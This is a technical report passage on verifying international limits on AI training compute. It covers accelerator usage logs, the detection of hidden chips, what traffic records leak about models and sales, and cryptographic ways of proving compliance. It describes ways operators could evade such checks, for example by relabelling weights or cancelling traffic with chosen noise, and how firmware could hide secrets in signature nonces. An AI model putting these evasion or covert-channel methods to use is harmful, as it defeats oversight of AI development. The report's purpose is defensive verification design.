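The devices need to list operations by accelerator because a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. B's running total would be 3,000, including A's 2,000, so adding it to A's total would give 5,000. A list with separate entries of 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B gives the correct total of 3,000.

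In the ten-job example, the first job's saved weights would leave with a signed copy of that job's list. The second job would load both and add its own operations. By the tenth job, the list would show about 10^25 operations, whatever labels the operator had used.

The operator might remove the list and present the weights as new data from outside, so outside data needs an auditor's explanation or a delay. The device would log a hash of that data for the auditor to match. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a limit of 10^26 operations per job and a three-month delay for outside data. Reaching 10^27 operations in stages would then take at least 30 months. For jobs running side by side, they think a delay of a few seconds might be enough to make cheating slow.

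Each entry needs 16 bytes for the identity and 12 for the count, so a list of a million sources takes about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider that small beside the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange, but an all-reduce divides those gigabytes into pieces. If 1,000 racks of 72 accelerators trained the 671-billion-parameter model from the previous section, each accelerator would send pieces of about 19 megabytes. A list of 72,000 sources takes 2 megabytes, so attaching it to every piece would add about 11 per cent to the traffic. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarise groups of sources, which would reduce the added traffic.

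The log counts everything that could have influenced a result, which isn't always what a rule is meant to limit. For example, a small model trained on text from a large one would inherit the large model's entire count. The log can also miss work whose results are never sent, such as failed attempts to generate reasoning examples for training, and reinforcement learning can discard many such attempts.

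A network adapter could attach and merge lists, authenticate their senders and hash data from outside, but it can't count operations. Those counts would have to come from the accelerator's performance counters, the code it runs or an estimate based on its power use. The adapter also can't attach lists to data that crosses NVLink. The simplest solution would be to treat all 72 accelerators in a rack as one source and assume that each could have influenced everything the rack sends.

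For a machine-hour cap, adapters might not need the accelerator's count. They could instead pass on lists of server-hours since each server's last restart. This would overstate the work of idle servers, but it would still link the ten jobs. Data on a server's own drives survives a restart, so the server would need either to have no drives of its own or to treat their contents as outside data.

### Undeclared hardware

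It would be hard to connect undeclared accelerators to a declared cluster if every listed device required the devices it connects to to have a key from the inventory. Baker and colleagues similarly propose that compliant chips check whether the other chips in their cluster run the approved software. Neither check affects an undeclared cluster that never connects to a declared one.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of AI agreements into three tasks: stopping violations in monitored facilities, keeping new chips from going anywhere else, and finding chips that are already hidden. Usage records serve the first task. As dangerous training comes to need less computing, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to become unworkable first, because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings.

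The table gives their descriptions and the time a facility would need to perform 10^24 operations (the draft treaty's limit for training) or 10^25 (the European threshold). The times are based on the assumption that each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

| H100-equivalents | What is visible from outside | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this size | 3 days | 29 days |
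| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 9.5 months | 8 years |

Satellites can usually find facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts) if nobody tries to hide them. This estimate rests on one image classifier, which found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out if the owner tries to hide them.

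Sales records provide a rough upper limit on the number of hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. If the parties also tracked every new chip from the factory, the number of hidden chips could not grow, and the parties would need to search for them only when the agreement began. But any chips they missed would become more dangerous over time, because better algorithms would reduce the computing needed to train a given model.

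## What usage records leak

Checking a whole cluster requires fuller records than server 17's sample, with a byte total for every pair of servers and the identities of all peers. These records don't include the content of the traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin count privacy among the advantages of bandwidth reports, which they think disclose no sensitive company data. They add that the reports could leak something about the models in use, depending on who sees them, but expect this to be easy to fix. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and warn that verification without restraint could compromise sensitive information.

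The verifier may be a rival state, and someone may steal its archive. A year of hourly records from 100,000 adapters, at 256 bytes per record, takes up about 224 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

### From bytes to model size

Suppose the records show that every server in a large training job sends 28 gigabytes a second, or about 100 terabytes an hour. An analyst guesses that each server holds one copy of the model, that gradients take two bytes per parameter and that steps last between 8 and 12 seconds. In a large all-reduce each server sends almost twice the size of its gradients per step, so:

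parameters ≈ (bytes sent per second × step time) ÷ (2 × bytes per gradient)

With 8-second steps this gives 28 × 10^9 × 8 ÷ 4 = 56 billion parameters, and with 12-second steps it gives 84 billion.

An hourly total supplies the 28 gigabytes but not the step time, which the analyst has to find elsewhere. The other guesses matter even more:

| How the job might really work | Implied parameters |
|---|---|
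| As the analyst guessed | 56 to 84 billion |
| Full sharding: each server stores part of the model and fetches the rest twice per step | 37 to 56 billion |
| Compression of gradients to one byte | 112 to 168 billion |
| Gradient accumulation: servers add up gradients over four passes of 8 to 12 seconds before exchanging them | 224 to 336 billion |

The sharding row is lower because sharding makes each server send about three times the gradients' size in data per step, instead of twice. The highest figure is nine times the lowest, and combining these methods would widen the gap further.

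The records are better for comparing the model sizes of two jobs than for estimating the size of one. If the operator uses the same methods and step time for both jobs, the unknown factors cancel out, and a later job that sends 56 gigabytes a second per server has a model about twice as large as the earlier one. A rival would probably value that ratio nearly as much as the size itself.

Totals can also reveal the training method. In the Azure test, DiLoCo could be told apart from ordinary training because its traffic came in separate spikes. With 10-second steps and averaging every 500 steps, the spikes would come 83 minutes apart. One-minute records would show that interval directly. It could also be worked out from hourly records, though more slowly, because about 28 per cent of hours would contain no spike.

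### Peers, durations and demand

The number of peers reflects how the operator has divided up the model. Two busy peers suggest a ring. In *SkeletonHunter*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025) mapped the connections in training jobs on Alibaba's cloud and found that one adapter in a 512-accelerator job needed to reach only nine others. Their map for a mixture-of-experts model differed from their map for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, so a rival might learn from peer lists which kind the operator is training.

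Job times can reveal research schedules. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports job data from a Japanese cluster of 100 servers, each with eight H100s, that a single project used to develop a medical language model. From mid-January to early March 2025, the project kept starting jobs on 17 to 32 servers. From mid-February, jobs on 3 to 16 servers became more common. Konishi and colleagues link this change to a move from continued pretraining (more general training of an existing model) to fine-tuning. A rival could see the shift from the start dates and sizes alone, but would have to guess what the project was for, which Konishi and colleagues knew.

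In the same data, jobs that users cancelled took up 73.5 per cent of accelerator time, because users set a high limit on training steps and stopped once a model had converged or training had become unproductive. A usage record wouldn't show why a job ended, but a series of short runs followed by one that lasts for weeks suggests that the operator has found settings it likes.

Anyone who sees the byte counts for inference can estimate sales from them. At 200 bytes per token, server 17's 14.4 gigabytes come to 72 million tokens in the hour. If all 512 servers were equally busy, the hall would produce about 37 billion tokens an hour, worth about $74,000 at an assumed price of $2 per million. The daily peak suggests which time zones the customers live in, and a drop after a competitor's launch would show how many had left.

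A large customer with its own gateway would appear in the records under its own key, and anyone reading them could see its demand hour by hour. Replacing the key with a fixed code name helps little, because an analyst could still identify the customer by matching a surge in traffic to a product launch.

### What researchers have inferred from traffic

Cloud companies already extract this kind of information from customers who prefer to keep it private, because they need it to find faults. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, used flow records that switches collect on a large training platform. These give addresses, sizes, times and durations, but no content. The method has three stages:

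1. It groups accelerators that exchange traffic, then merges groups that occupy the same servers. Each resulting group is one job.
2. It sorts the connections by type. Servers that hold successive layers of a model (pipeline parallelism) send each other flows of one consistent size, while gradient averaging produces flows of several sizes.
3. It finds the end of each training step from the gaps between bursts of averaging.

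From one minute of records, the first stage found 19 jobs among 2,880 accelerators, and the platform's internal users confirmed the result. The second stage classified every connection correctly in five jobs of 1,024 accelerators each. The third stage reconstructed the timeline of another 1,024-accelerator job to within 0.3 per cent. That timeline includes the step time, which was missing from the model-size example.

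Liu and colleagues' system, SkeletonHunter, needs less data to infer how a model is divided. Alibaba can't see how its customers divide their models, so SkeletonHunter reads only the throughput of each adapter, once a second. It converts each adapter's bursts into frequencies and groups the adapters whose frequencies match, since these do the same work in different copies of the model. It then infers the order of the pipeline from small delays between groups. The method also uses the number of accelerators in each job, which Alibaba knows and a usage record could reveal. Liu and colleagues report that 98.2 per cent of the system's alarms about network faults were correct, but this is only indirect evidence that the inferred layouts were right. They say the inference can fail on debugging jobs and on new ways of dividing a model.

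Attacks on much smaller systems give similar evidence. *FLARE* (2025) describes an eavesdropper on encrypted Wi-Fi who tries to tell whether a device is training a convolutional network (typically for images) or a recurrent one (typically for sequences). *FLINT* (2026) infers architecture from the radio layer of a 5G network, without seeing individual packets. These broad categories are much less detailed than the design of a particular frontier model.

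The best-known result comes from *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study by McDonald and Bar Or (2025) that tested whether someone watching encrypted chatbot traffic could recognise the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times, and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets from 28 commercial models. For 17 of the models, they project that an eavesdropper could pick out at least a fifth of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic. They extrapolated from a much smaller test set, so the "no false alarms" claim deserves some caution.

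Whisper Leak depends on the order of the packets, and coarser data weakened it. When McDonald and Bar Or simulated sending tokens in groups of five or more, most of the risk disappeared for most of the models they tested, though GPT-4o mini remained vulnerable. An hourly total for server 17 combines 72 million tokens, or about 144,000 replies of 500 tokens each, and does not record their order.

The table compares what these studies used with what hourly totals for each peer would offer.

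| Inference | Data used | Possible from hourly totals? |
|---|---|---|
| Which servers share a job (Jiang and colleagues) | Who communicated with whom in one minute | Yes, unless servers change jobs within the hour |
| Type of each connection (Jiang and colleagues) | Size and time of each flow | Partly, since heavy and light connections would differ |
| Layout from rhythm (Liu and colleagues) | Throughput every second | No |
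| Phase of a project (Konishi and colleagues) | Job sizes and start dates | Yes |
| Topic of a chat (McDonald and Bar Or) | Size and timing of each packet | No, on a busy server |

Totals can also reveal private information about inference. McDonald and Bar Or cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that the number of tokens in a reply can depend on private details such as the target language of a translation. A record that covered one customer on a quiet server could reveal similar details.

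### Finer records, outside facts and long archives

An analyst needs at least two readings per cycle to see a repeating pattern. Liu and colleagues put a typical training round at about 30 seconds, so the readings would have to be no more than 15 seconds apart. One-second records therefore expose the rhythm of such a job, which one-minute records blur. But one-minute readings from the Japanese cluster still showed that two of the eight ports on one server carried less than half the traffic of the other six.

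Precise timestamps can also leak information between customers on shared machines. *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that a customer can infer from gaps in its own timeline when other customers' jobs were running. An operator would create the same leak by giving each customer the records for its own jobs.

An analyst can learn more by combining the totals with public facts. Suppose the operator releases the model from the earlier example and announces that it has 70 billion parameters. If the analyst's other guesses were right, each step moved 280 gigabytes per server, so steps lasted 10 seconds. If the job ran for 30 days, it took about 259,000 steps. If the records show 128 servers, or 1,024 accelerators, the job performed about 10^24 operations at the speed assumed earlier for a machine-hour cap. At six operations per parameter per token,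 that is roughly 2.5 trillion tokens of training data, a figure the operator may never have published. With power readings, which the verifier might already hold for checking downtime, the analyst could estimate the speed of these particular machines instead of assuming it.

The analyst can then use what they learned from the released model to interpret records of jobs that the operator still keeps secret. Later disclosures can also make old records more revealing. If a research paper or a former employee explained the operator's compression method in 2028, the analyst could learn more from the records from 2026.

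Months of records also improve the estimates. If a daily figure varies randomly by 10 per cent, the average of 100 independent days varies by only 1 per cent. Averaging does not correct a wrong guess about compression. Months of records can also reveal an operator's habits. If its last three models each went on sale about 90 days after a long training job ended, a rival could predict when the fourth would go on sale.

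The claim that bandwidth reports are private enough is strongest for the operator's most valuable secrets, because totals contain no weights, code or prompts. *CloakLM* (2026) rates even timing attacks on shared network adapters as able to recover only coarse properties, such as model size or architecture. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that bandwidth limits can't distinguish inference on one model from inference on another, which weakens verification but helps privacy. The claim is much weaker for model growth, research schedules and demand. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest encrypting the traffic, which protects its contents but leaves every total unchanged. Noise, rounding or proofs that reveal only whether a limit was met would protect this information better.

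### Messages hidden inside the records

The leaks described so far come from accurate figures, but firmware could also be written to leak secrets. An adapter handles the data that accelerators exchange, so malicious firmware could copy secrets from that data and pass them to the verifier inside valid records. The verifier might have written the firmware, or a government might have pressed the manufacturer to include it. Cankaya and colleagues plan for a similar danger at the edge of a data centre, where their design must prevent the verifier from extracting anything except hashes.

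The simplest place to hide data in a usage record is its unused space. Cankaya and colleagues cite a demonstration that hid messages in the padding bytes of network packets, and the same method would work in a 256-byte record with a few spare bytes. The parties can require those bytes to be zero and reject any record in which they are not.

Digits that nobody can check are harder to deal with. If the record gives times to the nanosecond, the last 20 bits of each time cover about a millisecond. Firmware could set those bits freely and hide 40 bits of data in the start and end times together. Changing the last 16 bits of a byte count alters it by at most 65,535 bytes, or 0.03 per cent of what server 17 sends in a minute. Cankaya and colleagues want rules to limit how much unverifiable data of this kind, including precise timestamps and temperature readings, may leave a facility.

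The signature has the most room. Each P-384 signature uses a new secret random number, u, and has two halves, r and s. If k is the adapter's secret key, z is a number taken from the record's hash and q is a fixed constant, then:

s = u⁻¹(z + r × k) mod q

Anyone who knows k can rearrange this to recover u:

u = s⁻¹(z + r × k) mod q

Normally u is noise. But firmware could use an encrypted message as u, and a verifier who had arranged to know k could read 48 bytes from every signature. An adapter that signed one record a minute could leak 69 kilobytes a day, and 100,000 adapters could together leak 6.9 gigabytes. In principle, they could send all 1.342 terabytes of the 671-billion-parameter model in about 194 days. Signing once an hour would stretch that to about 32 years, but a 32-byte encryption key would still fit in one signature.

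The operator could inspect every record without detecting a hidden message, because a well-encrypted message looks the same as a random number. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the operator can check each hash sent to the verifier by recomputing it, since a given input has only one correct hash. But a record has a vast number of valid signatures, and the operator can't check how the adapter chose u without the secret key. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the two sides generate encryption keys jointly, so that neither controls the result. A similar procedure for u would close most of this channel, but current adapters are not known to support one.

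Firmware could also encode a message in the timing of its records. This is easier to prevent because the operator delivers the records and can hold them until fixed times.

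## Proving compliance while disclosing less

To enforce the no-training rule, a verifier only needs to know whether a server's traffic stayed under a limit. Exact totals contain extra detail that a rival could use to estimate model growth, research schedules and sales. An operator can withhold this detail by methods ranging from rounding a number to proving a statement about records that the verifier never sees. With the methods that need little computation, the verifier mostly has to accept weaker evidence or trust the adapter more. Cryptography can avoid some of that, but the computation it needs depends on how complicated the rule is.

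### Rounding and delay

Each adapter could round its hourly total up to the next whole terabyte before signing. Server 17's 14.4 gigabytes would become 1 terabyte, as would the total of almost any server doing light inference, so nobody could work out token sales from the record. A server training at 2 gigabytes a second sends 7.2 terabytes in an hour and would report 8. Rounding takes almost no computation, and the verifier doesn't have to trust anything new.

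Rounding makes it harder for the verifier to tell small totals apart. The DiLoCo run in the Azure test moved only about 100 gigabytes, so its rounded records would look the same as those of an inference server. Rounding also doesn't hide large differences, so a rival could still see that a model had probably doubled in size. Wider bands, such as 100 to 1,000 terabytes, would hide the doubling. But if a server's traffic fluctuates around the edge of a band, the share of hours in the upper band reveals its approximate average.

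Delaying the release of records protects information that is sensitive only for a time, such as a launch date, but it also delays enforcement. If the operator released records after 90 days, a 36-day run that reached the European threshold would have been over for 54 days before the verifier saw its first record. Delay is better suited to detailed records that the verifier needs only in a dispute, provided the verifier also gets some evidence sooner.

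### Pass or fail

An adapter could check its own measurements against a limit and sign only "pass" or "fail". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a more ambitious version, in which processors enclosed with the accelerators combine their measurements into a single claim, for example that training a model took fewer than a set number of operations. The verifier learns that the claim is true but not how many operations the training took.

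This takes negligible computation, but the verifier has to trust the device much more. With only signed passes, the verifier has no totals to compare between servers, and a bug in the adapter's arithmetic would produce an incorrect pass with a valid signature. The proposal addresses this by making the whole design open to inspection and sealing the hardware in an enclosure that erases its signing key if anyone tampers with it. Current DPUs were not built to that standard.

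A series of yes-or-no answers can also reveal the total almost exactly. If the verifier may choose a new limit for each question, it can halve the range of possible totals every time, so 20 questions about the same hour would narrow the range to about a millionth of its original size. The parties should therefore fix the limits in their agreement and have the adapter reject any others.

### Nuclear information barriers

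Arms-control researchers have worked on similar devices since the 1990s. An inspector may want to confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from a warhead, but the radiation spectrum that would confirm it also reveals secrets about the weapon's design. An information barrier is a box that contains the detector and a computer and shows the inspector only a green or red light. Under the Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002), the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment to check whether plutonium was present, whether its mix of isotopes was typical of weapons, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. The equipment never went into regular use.

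The host country feared that the box might store or transmit the secret measurement, so it wanted control of the electronics. The inspectors feared that the host could then add a hidden switch to turn the light green. One remedy is to build many identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take home and dismantle. The host keeps the box that made the measurement, since it may still contain secrets. Britain and Norway, which began working together on warhead verification in 2007, designed a barrier jointly so that both would understand every part.

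Random selection would work well for adapters, because manufacturers make them in large numbers. Dismantling one would prove much less, because a modern DPU has billions of transistors. The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor with a few thousand transistors, partly because it is simple enough to examine.

The parties could instead trust a shared facility to check the records. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre that both states have inspected and that runs privacy-preserving checks. Adapters could encrypt their full records so that only this facility could read them. It could match every pair of servers' totals, map the clusters and release only the result. An ordinary computer that can read the records can do these checks easily, but doing them on hidden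 data takes much more computation. A single break-in at the facility could expose everyone's records. Harack and colleagues think that serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable within a few years.

### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation reveals a sum without revealing the numbers in it. Suppose servers 17, 18 and 19 sent 2, 3 and 1 terabytes. Each pair of adapters shares a secret random number: 41 for servers 17 and 18, 28 for 17 and 19, and 65 for 18 and 19. In each pair, the lower-numbered server adds the secret to its total and the higher-numbered one subtracts it. All arithmetic is modulo 100, keeping only the remainder after division by 100.

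| Server | True total | Calculation | Signed figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2 | 2 + 41 + 28 | 71 |
| 18 | 3 | 3 − 41 + 65 | 27 |
| 19 | 1 | 1 − 28 − 65 = −92 | 8 |
| Sum | 6 | | 106, which leaves 6 |

Every secret is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel in the sum. The verifier learns that the three servers sent 6 terabytes in total, but each signed figure on its own looks like a random number.

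With masks, the verifier can check each adapter's signature and add up the masked totals itself, so it doesn't have to trust the operator's sum. Kursawe, Danezis and Kohlweiss designed several protocols of this kind for electricity meters and tried them on a production meter (*Privacy-friendly Aggregation for the Smart-grid*). In the protocol that needs the least communication, each pair of meters agrees on a key once, then hashes it with the reading's number to get a new mask for each reading. The meters' values are 32 bits long, which is too short for an adapter's byte totals.

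Each of the 4,608 adapters in server 17's hall would store 4,607 keys, or about 150 kilobytes, and compute 4,607 hashes per record, both of which are easily manageable. Missing records are a bigger problem. If server 18 failed to report, the other two figures would add up to 79, a meaningless number. The remaining adapters could correct the sum by revealing the masks they shared with server 18, but that would expose server 18's total if its record turned up later. With smaller groups, a missing record would affect fewer adapters.

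Kursawe and colleagues also describe a leak check that a verifier might adapt. A water company meters the water entering a street and compares it with the sum of the houses' readings, computed so that each reading stays hidden. The verifier could likewise put a trusted counter on the hall's external link and compare its count with the adapters' combined total for that link. Traffic from an unlisted adapter would appear as a mismatch. The method cannot show which server was responsible, and it would miss traffic that stayed inside the hall.

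### Commitments and range proofs

A commitment fixes a hidden number so that its owner cannot change it later. The Pedersen commitment, which many privacy protocols use, has a convenient property: multiplying several commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers. With public constants g, h and p, a total r and a secret random number o, it is:

C = g^r × h^o mod p

"Mod p" means keeping the remainder after division by p. The product of two commitments is g^(r₁+r₂) × h^(o₁+o₂) mod p, because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. The table uses the same three servers with g = 2, h = 3 and p = 23. These constants are far too small to be secure.

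| Server | Total r | Random number o | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 18 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 19 | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Together | 6 | 15 | 6 × 3 × 12 = 216, which leaves 9 |

The adapters sign 6, 3 and 12, and the verifier multiplies them mod 23 to get 9. If the operator then announces a total of 6 and a combined random number of 15, the verifier computes 2^6 × 3^15 mod 23. This also gives 9, so the announced total is correct.

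The operator may also want to hide the total and prove only that it does not exceed a limit L. The verifier can divide g^L by the combined commitment to get a commitment to L minus the total. The operator must then prove that this difference is not negative. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for checking quantities in supply chains, notes that multiplying commitments is not enough for this step, which requires a zero-knowledge range proof. This is because the arithmetic wraps around, so −2 looks like an enormous positive number.

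One kind of range proof uses binary digits. If the limit is 10 and the total is 6, the difference is 4, or 0100 in binary. The operator commits to each digit separately, proves that each one is 0 or 1, and shows that the digits combine to give the committed difference. If the total were 12, the difference would be −2, which no set of four binary digits can represent, so the operator could not produce a valid proof.

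The same method could restore double-entry checking. The commitment to the bytes server 17 sent, divided by the commitment to the bytes server 18 received, is a commitment to the difference, and a range proof can show that this difference is within the tolerance. The verifier would still learn that the two servers had communicated. Finding the size of a cluster is harder because it depends on which servers are connected to each other, and that can't be worked out from sums.

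Pedersen commitments are also well suited to long-term archives. Someone who stole the archive could not recover a total from its commitment, even with unlimited computing power, because every possible total fits the commitment with some random number. If the underlying mathematics were broken in the future, an operator could open an old commitment to a false total, so the parties would have to settle old accounts before then.

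### The smart-meter precedent

Electricity companies faced a similar conflict when they wanted to charge different prices at different times of day. Half-hourly readings can reveal when people eat, pray or leave home, and in 2009 the Dutch Senate stopped a law that would have made smart meters compulsory. Rial and Danezis (2010), in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering*, showed that a company could calculate such bills without seeing the readings:

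1. The meter commits to each reading, then signs the commitment together with a number that goes up by one each time.
2. The meter gives the readings, the random numbers and the signatures to the customer.
3. The customer's phone or computer applies the published prices and works out the bill.
4. The customer sends the bill, the signed commitments and one combined random number to the company.
5. The company raises each commitment to the power of the price for that half-hour, multiplies the results and checks that they match the bill.

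For usage records, the adapter would act as the meter, the operator as the customer and the verifier as the electricity company. The signed record would contain a commitment to each total instead of the total itself. The prices would become weights. If every weight is 1, the bill is the sum of the totals. Higher weights could make an hour on a faster accelerator count for more, which a machine-hour cap needs as hardware improves.

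The meter does little work. Microsoft's *Privacy-friendly smart metering* (2016), a guide for manufacturers, specifies two exponentiations and one multiplication for each commitment. The meter doesn't send the commitments, since the customer's device can reconstruct them. The only extra data is one 256-byte signature per batch, which adds about 2 per cent to a month of half-hourly readings.

Rial and Danezis kept the calculation out of the meter because a simple meter is cheaper and easier to certify, and because the company can change its prices without replacing or updating the meter. This is a good argument against putting pass-or-fail rules in the adapter's firmware, since the parties would have to approve new firmware whenever a rule changed. An existing adapter might need even less modification if the operator added a separate device. *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing* (2010)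 takes that approach with meters.

The verifier could still abuse the choice of prices. A price of 1 for a single hour and 0 for every other hour would reveal that hour's total, so the parties would have to agree on the prices in advance. The operator might also leave out inconvenient records. Rial and Danezis note that their basic scheme works only if the company knows how many readings to expect. If it doesn't, they suggest that the meter could sign a count of the readings at the end of each period.

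They also considered a meter that secretly helps the company. If the company knew the starting value of the meter's random-number generator, it could open every commitment. In their modified version, the meter signs the plain readings and the customer makes the commitments. The customer then proves that it has the meter's signature without handing it over. For usage records, this would also stop malicious firmware from hiding messages in signatures, because the verifier would never receive the signatures. But the method is efficient only with signatures designed for such proofs, and the P-384 signatures that NVIDIA's current adapters produce were not. In *Prezta* (2026), which proves that access to a system follows a security policy, checking an ordinary RSA signature inside the proof was one of the two main causes of delay.

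The precedent is weaker on security. All these protocols assume that the meter resists tampering. A household has little to gain from breaking into its own meter, but a state operator could spend millions on breaking into a single adapter.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much a published figure can depend on any one protected item, such as one customer's traffic. For any set of possible outputs, it requires:

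probability with the item ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. The number ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss, and smaller values give more protection. For a total, the usual method is to add random noise x from the Laplace distribution:

probability density of x = (1 ÷ 2b) × e^(−|x| ÷ b), where b = Δ ÷ ε

Δ is the most that one protected item can change the total, and b is the average size of the noise, ignoring its sign.

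If all 512 servers are as busy as server 17, the hall sends about 7.4 terabytes in an hour. If no customer accounts for more than 1 gigabyte of that and ε = 0.1, the noise scale b is 10 gigabytes, or 0.14 per cent of the total. This noise protects every customer but barely changes the total the verifier receives. If 16 servers started training at 2 gigabytes a second each, they would add 115 terabytes an hour, far more than the noise could explain.

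Noise large enough to hide whole jobs would hide the forbidden job along with the permitted ones. If the protected item is any job of up to 115 terabytes an hour, b rises to 1,150 terabytes, about 156 times the hall's honest traffic. Better statistics would not help, because by definition an alarm can be at most e^ε times as likely with the job as without it. With ε = 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the verifier would catch the job at most 1.1 per cent of the time. Catching it 95 per cent of the time would require ε to be at least 4.6, which is very weak protection. Noise can therefore protect customers within a total, but it cannot hide every training run if the verifier must be able to detect some of them.

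Repeated reports weaken the protection because their privacy losses add up. A month of hourly reports at ε = 0.1 has a combined bound of 72, which gives practically no protection. To keep the month's loss to 1, each hourly report would need ε = 1/720 and average noise of 720 gigabytes, about 10 per cent of the hourly total. The 16-server job would still be detectable with that much noise, but the noise could easily hide the DiLoCo run from the Azure test. Reporting a single monthly total would mean adding the 720 gigabytes of noise only once, to about 5,300 terabytes. More careful accounting gives a smaller combined bound for long series of reports, but the loss still grows.

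An operator that chose its own noise could pick a large negative number to cancel out the usage from a forbidden job. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) deals with this for people who report data to a server. Each person commits to the data and a random number, the server then supplies a second random number, and the person proves that the report used both. Neither side can control the noise, and the server can't subtract it because it doesn't know the person's random number. An operator could report usage to a verifier in the same way.

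### Proofs over committed logs

A general zero-knowledge proof can cover any rule that the parties can write as a program. The operator runs the program on its hidden records and produces a proof that the answer is correct. An honest operator can always produce a proof, a dishonest one has a negligible chance of getting a false answer accepted, and the verifier learns only the answer.

The American think tank FDD (2026) tried this with vulnerability scans from three real networks, labelled as oil and gas companies. FDD played the government's part and asked whether each of 38 known software flaws was present. It received only yes-or-no answers with proofs, but could still identify flaws that all three networks shared. Adapting an existing proof system took several weeks of engineering. A proof cannot show that a company scanned all its machines, so FDD says that without outside checks the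 method amounts to "cryptographically certified self-attestation". Records signed by an adapter would at least come from a device that the verifier could identify.

*Towards Verifiable Network Telemetry without Special Purpose Hardware* (An, Zhu et al., 2025) describes a prototype that is the closest work to usage records. Four simulated routers published a hash of their traffic logs every five seconds. A program then checked the logs against the hashes, combined the logs and computed answers to queries about the totals. It ran inside RISC Zero, a virtual machine that produces a proof that a program ran correctly.

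| Step, for 3,000 log entries | Result |
|---|---|
| Prove that the logs were combined correctly | 87 minutes |
| Prove the answer to one question | 16 minutes |
| Verify a proof | 3 milliseconds |
| Size of a proof | 256 bytes |

At that rate each entry takes about 1.7 seconds. The hall's 4,608 adapters produce about 110,000 hourly records a day, which one such workstation would take 2.2 days to combine. Keeping up with one-minute records would take about 134 workstations. This computation would be unnecessary for a plain sum, since the verifier could multiply a day's Pedersen commitments on one ordinary processor.

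Most of the 87 minutes went on updating a tree of hashes inside the virtual machine. An and colleagues estimate that 3,000 entries need about 35,000 hashes, and cite a specialised system that proves 600,000 hashes a second on a laptop. If the rest of the work could be made as efficient, the total would fall to seconds. General-purpose systems also need a minimum time for each proof. In *Prezta*, an empty program took 3.8 seconds to prove in RISC Zero, so proving every one-minute record in the hall separately would occupy about 290 machines. Operators should therefore prove many records together. These comparisons are rough, because published figures often come from different workloads and hardware, as *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems* (Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak, 2026) warns.

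Checking a proof is rarely the bottleneck. In *zkSTAR* (2025), a system that lets utilities prove results about private sensor data to a regulator, nearly all proofs took less than 1.5 seconds to check.

Proofs can leak information through their size and timing. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on proofs for commercial AI services, requires that secrets not affect a proof's size, when it arrives or whether it fails. The prototype from An and colleagues would not fully meet this standard, because its public output grows by about 59 bytes per entry and so reveals roughly how many entries there were. Usage records avoid that leak if every adapter produces one per period, even when idle. The operator should also send its proofs at fixed times.

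### Proving the training run itself

A proof about byte totals cannot show how many operations an accelerator performed. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposed proving facts about the training computation, with a DPU or network tap as an independent witness. Baker and colleagues had earlier cited an estimate that such proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive.

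The proposal avoids most of that overhead by checking samples. Before training, the operator publishes hashes of its data, starting weights and training procedure. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results while the DPU or tap hashes the messages between servers. The verifier then picks steps at random, and the operator reruns each one and proves that a random sample of the numbers agrees with the published hashes. With 4,605 samples, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1 per cent of the numbers is about 10^−20.

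The proofs also carry a running count of operations:

F(t) = F(t−1) + operations in step t, with F(t) ≤ declared limit

The verifier sees the limit but not the details of the training procedure, though it could still infer the number of layers and the approximate size of the model. Network adapters would help to catch an operator that ran more steps than it declared, because the verifier could compare the number of gradient exchanges with the declared number of steps. An operator that secretly used twice as much data as declared would fail at least one of seven random checks about 99 per cent of the time.

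Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only a limit on operations would cost $15,000 to $25,000, and that a broader mix of checks would cost about 0.33 per cent of a $100 million training run. Making the accelerators give exactly the same result when they repeat a calculation would cost more. Together with the hashing, it would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training. They measured the slowdown from repeatable results on eight accelerators with a seven-billion-parameter model, but most of the other figures are calculated.

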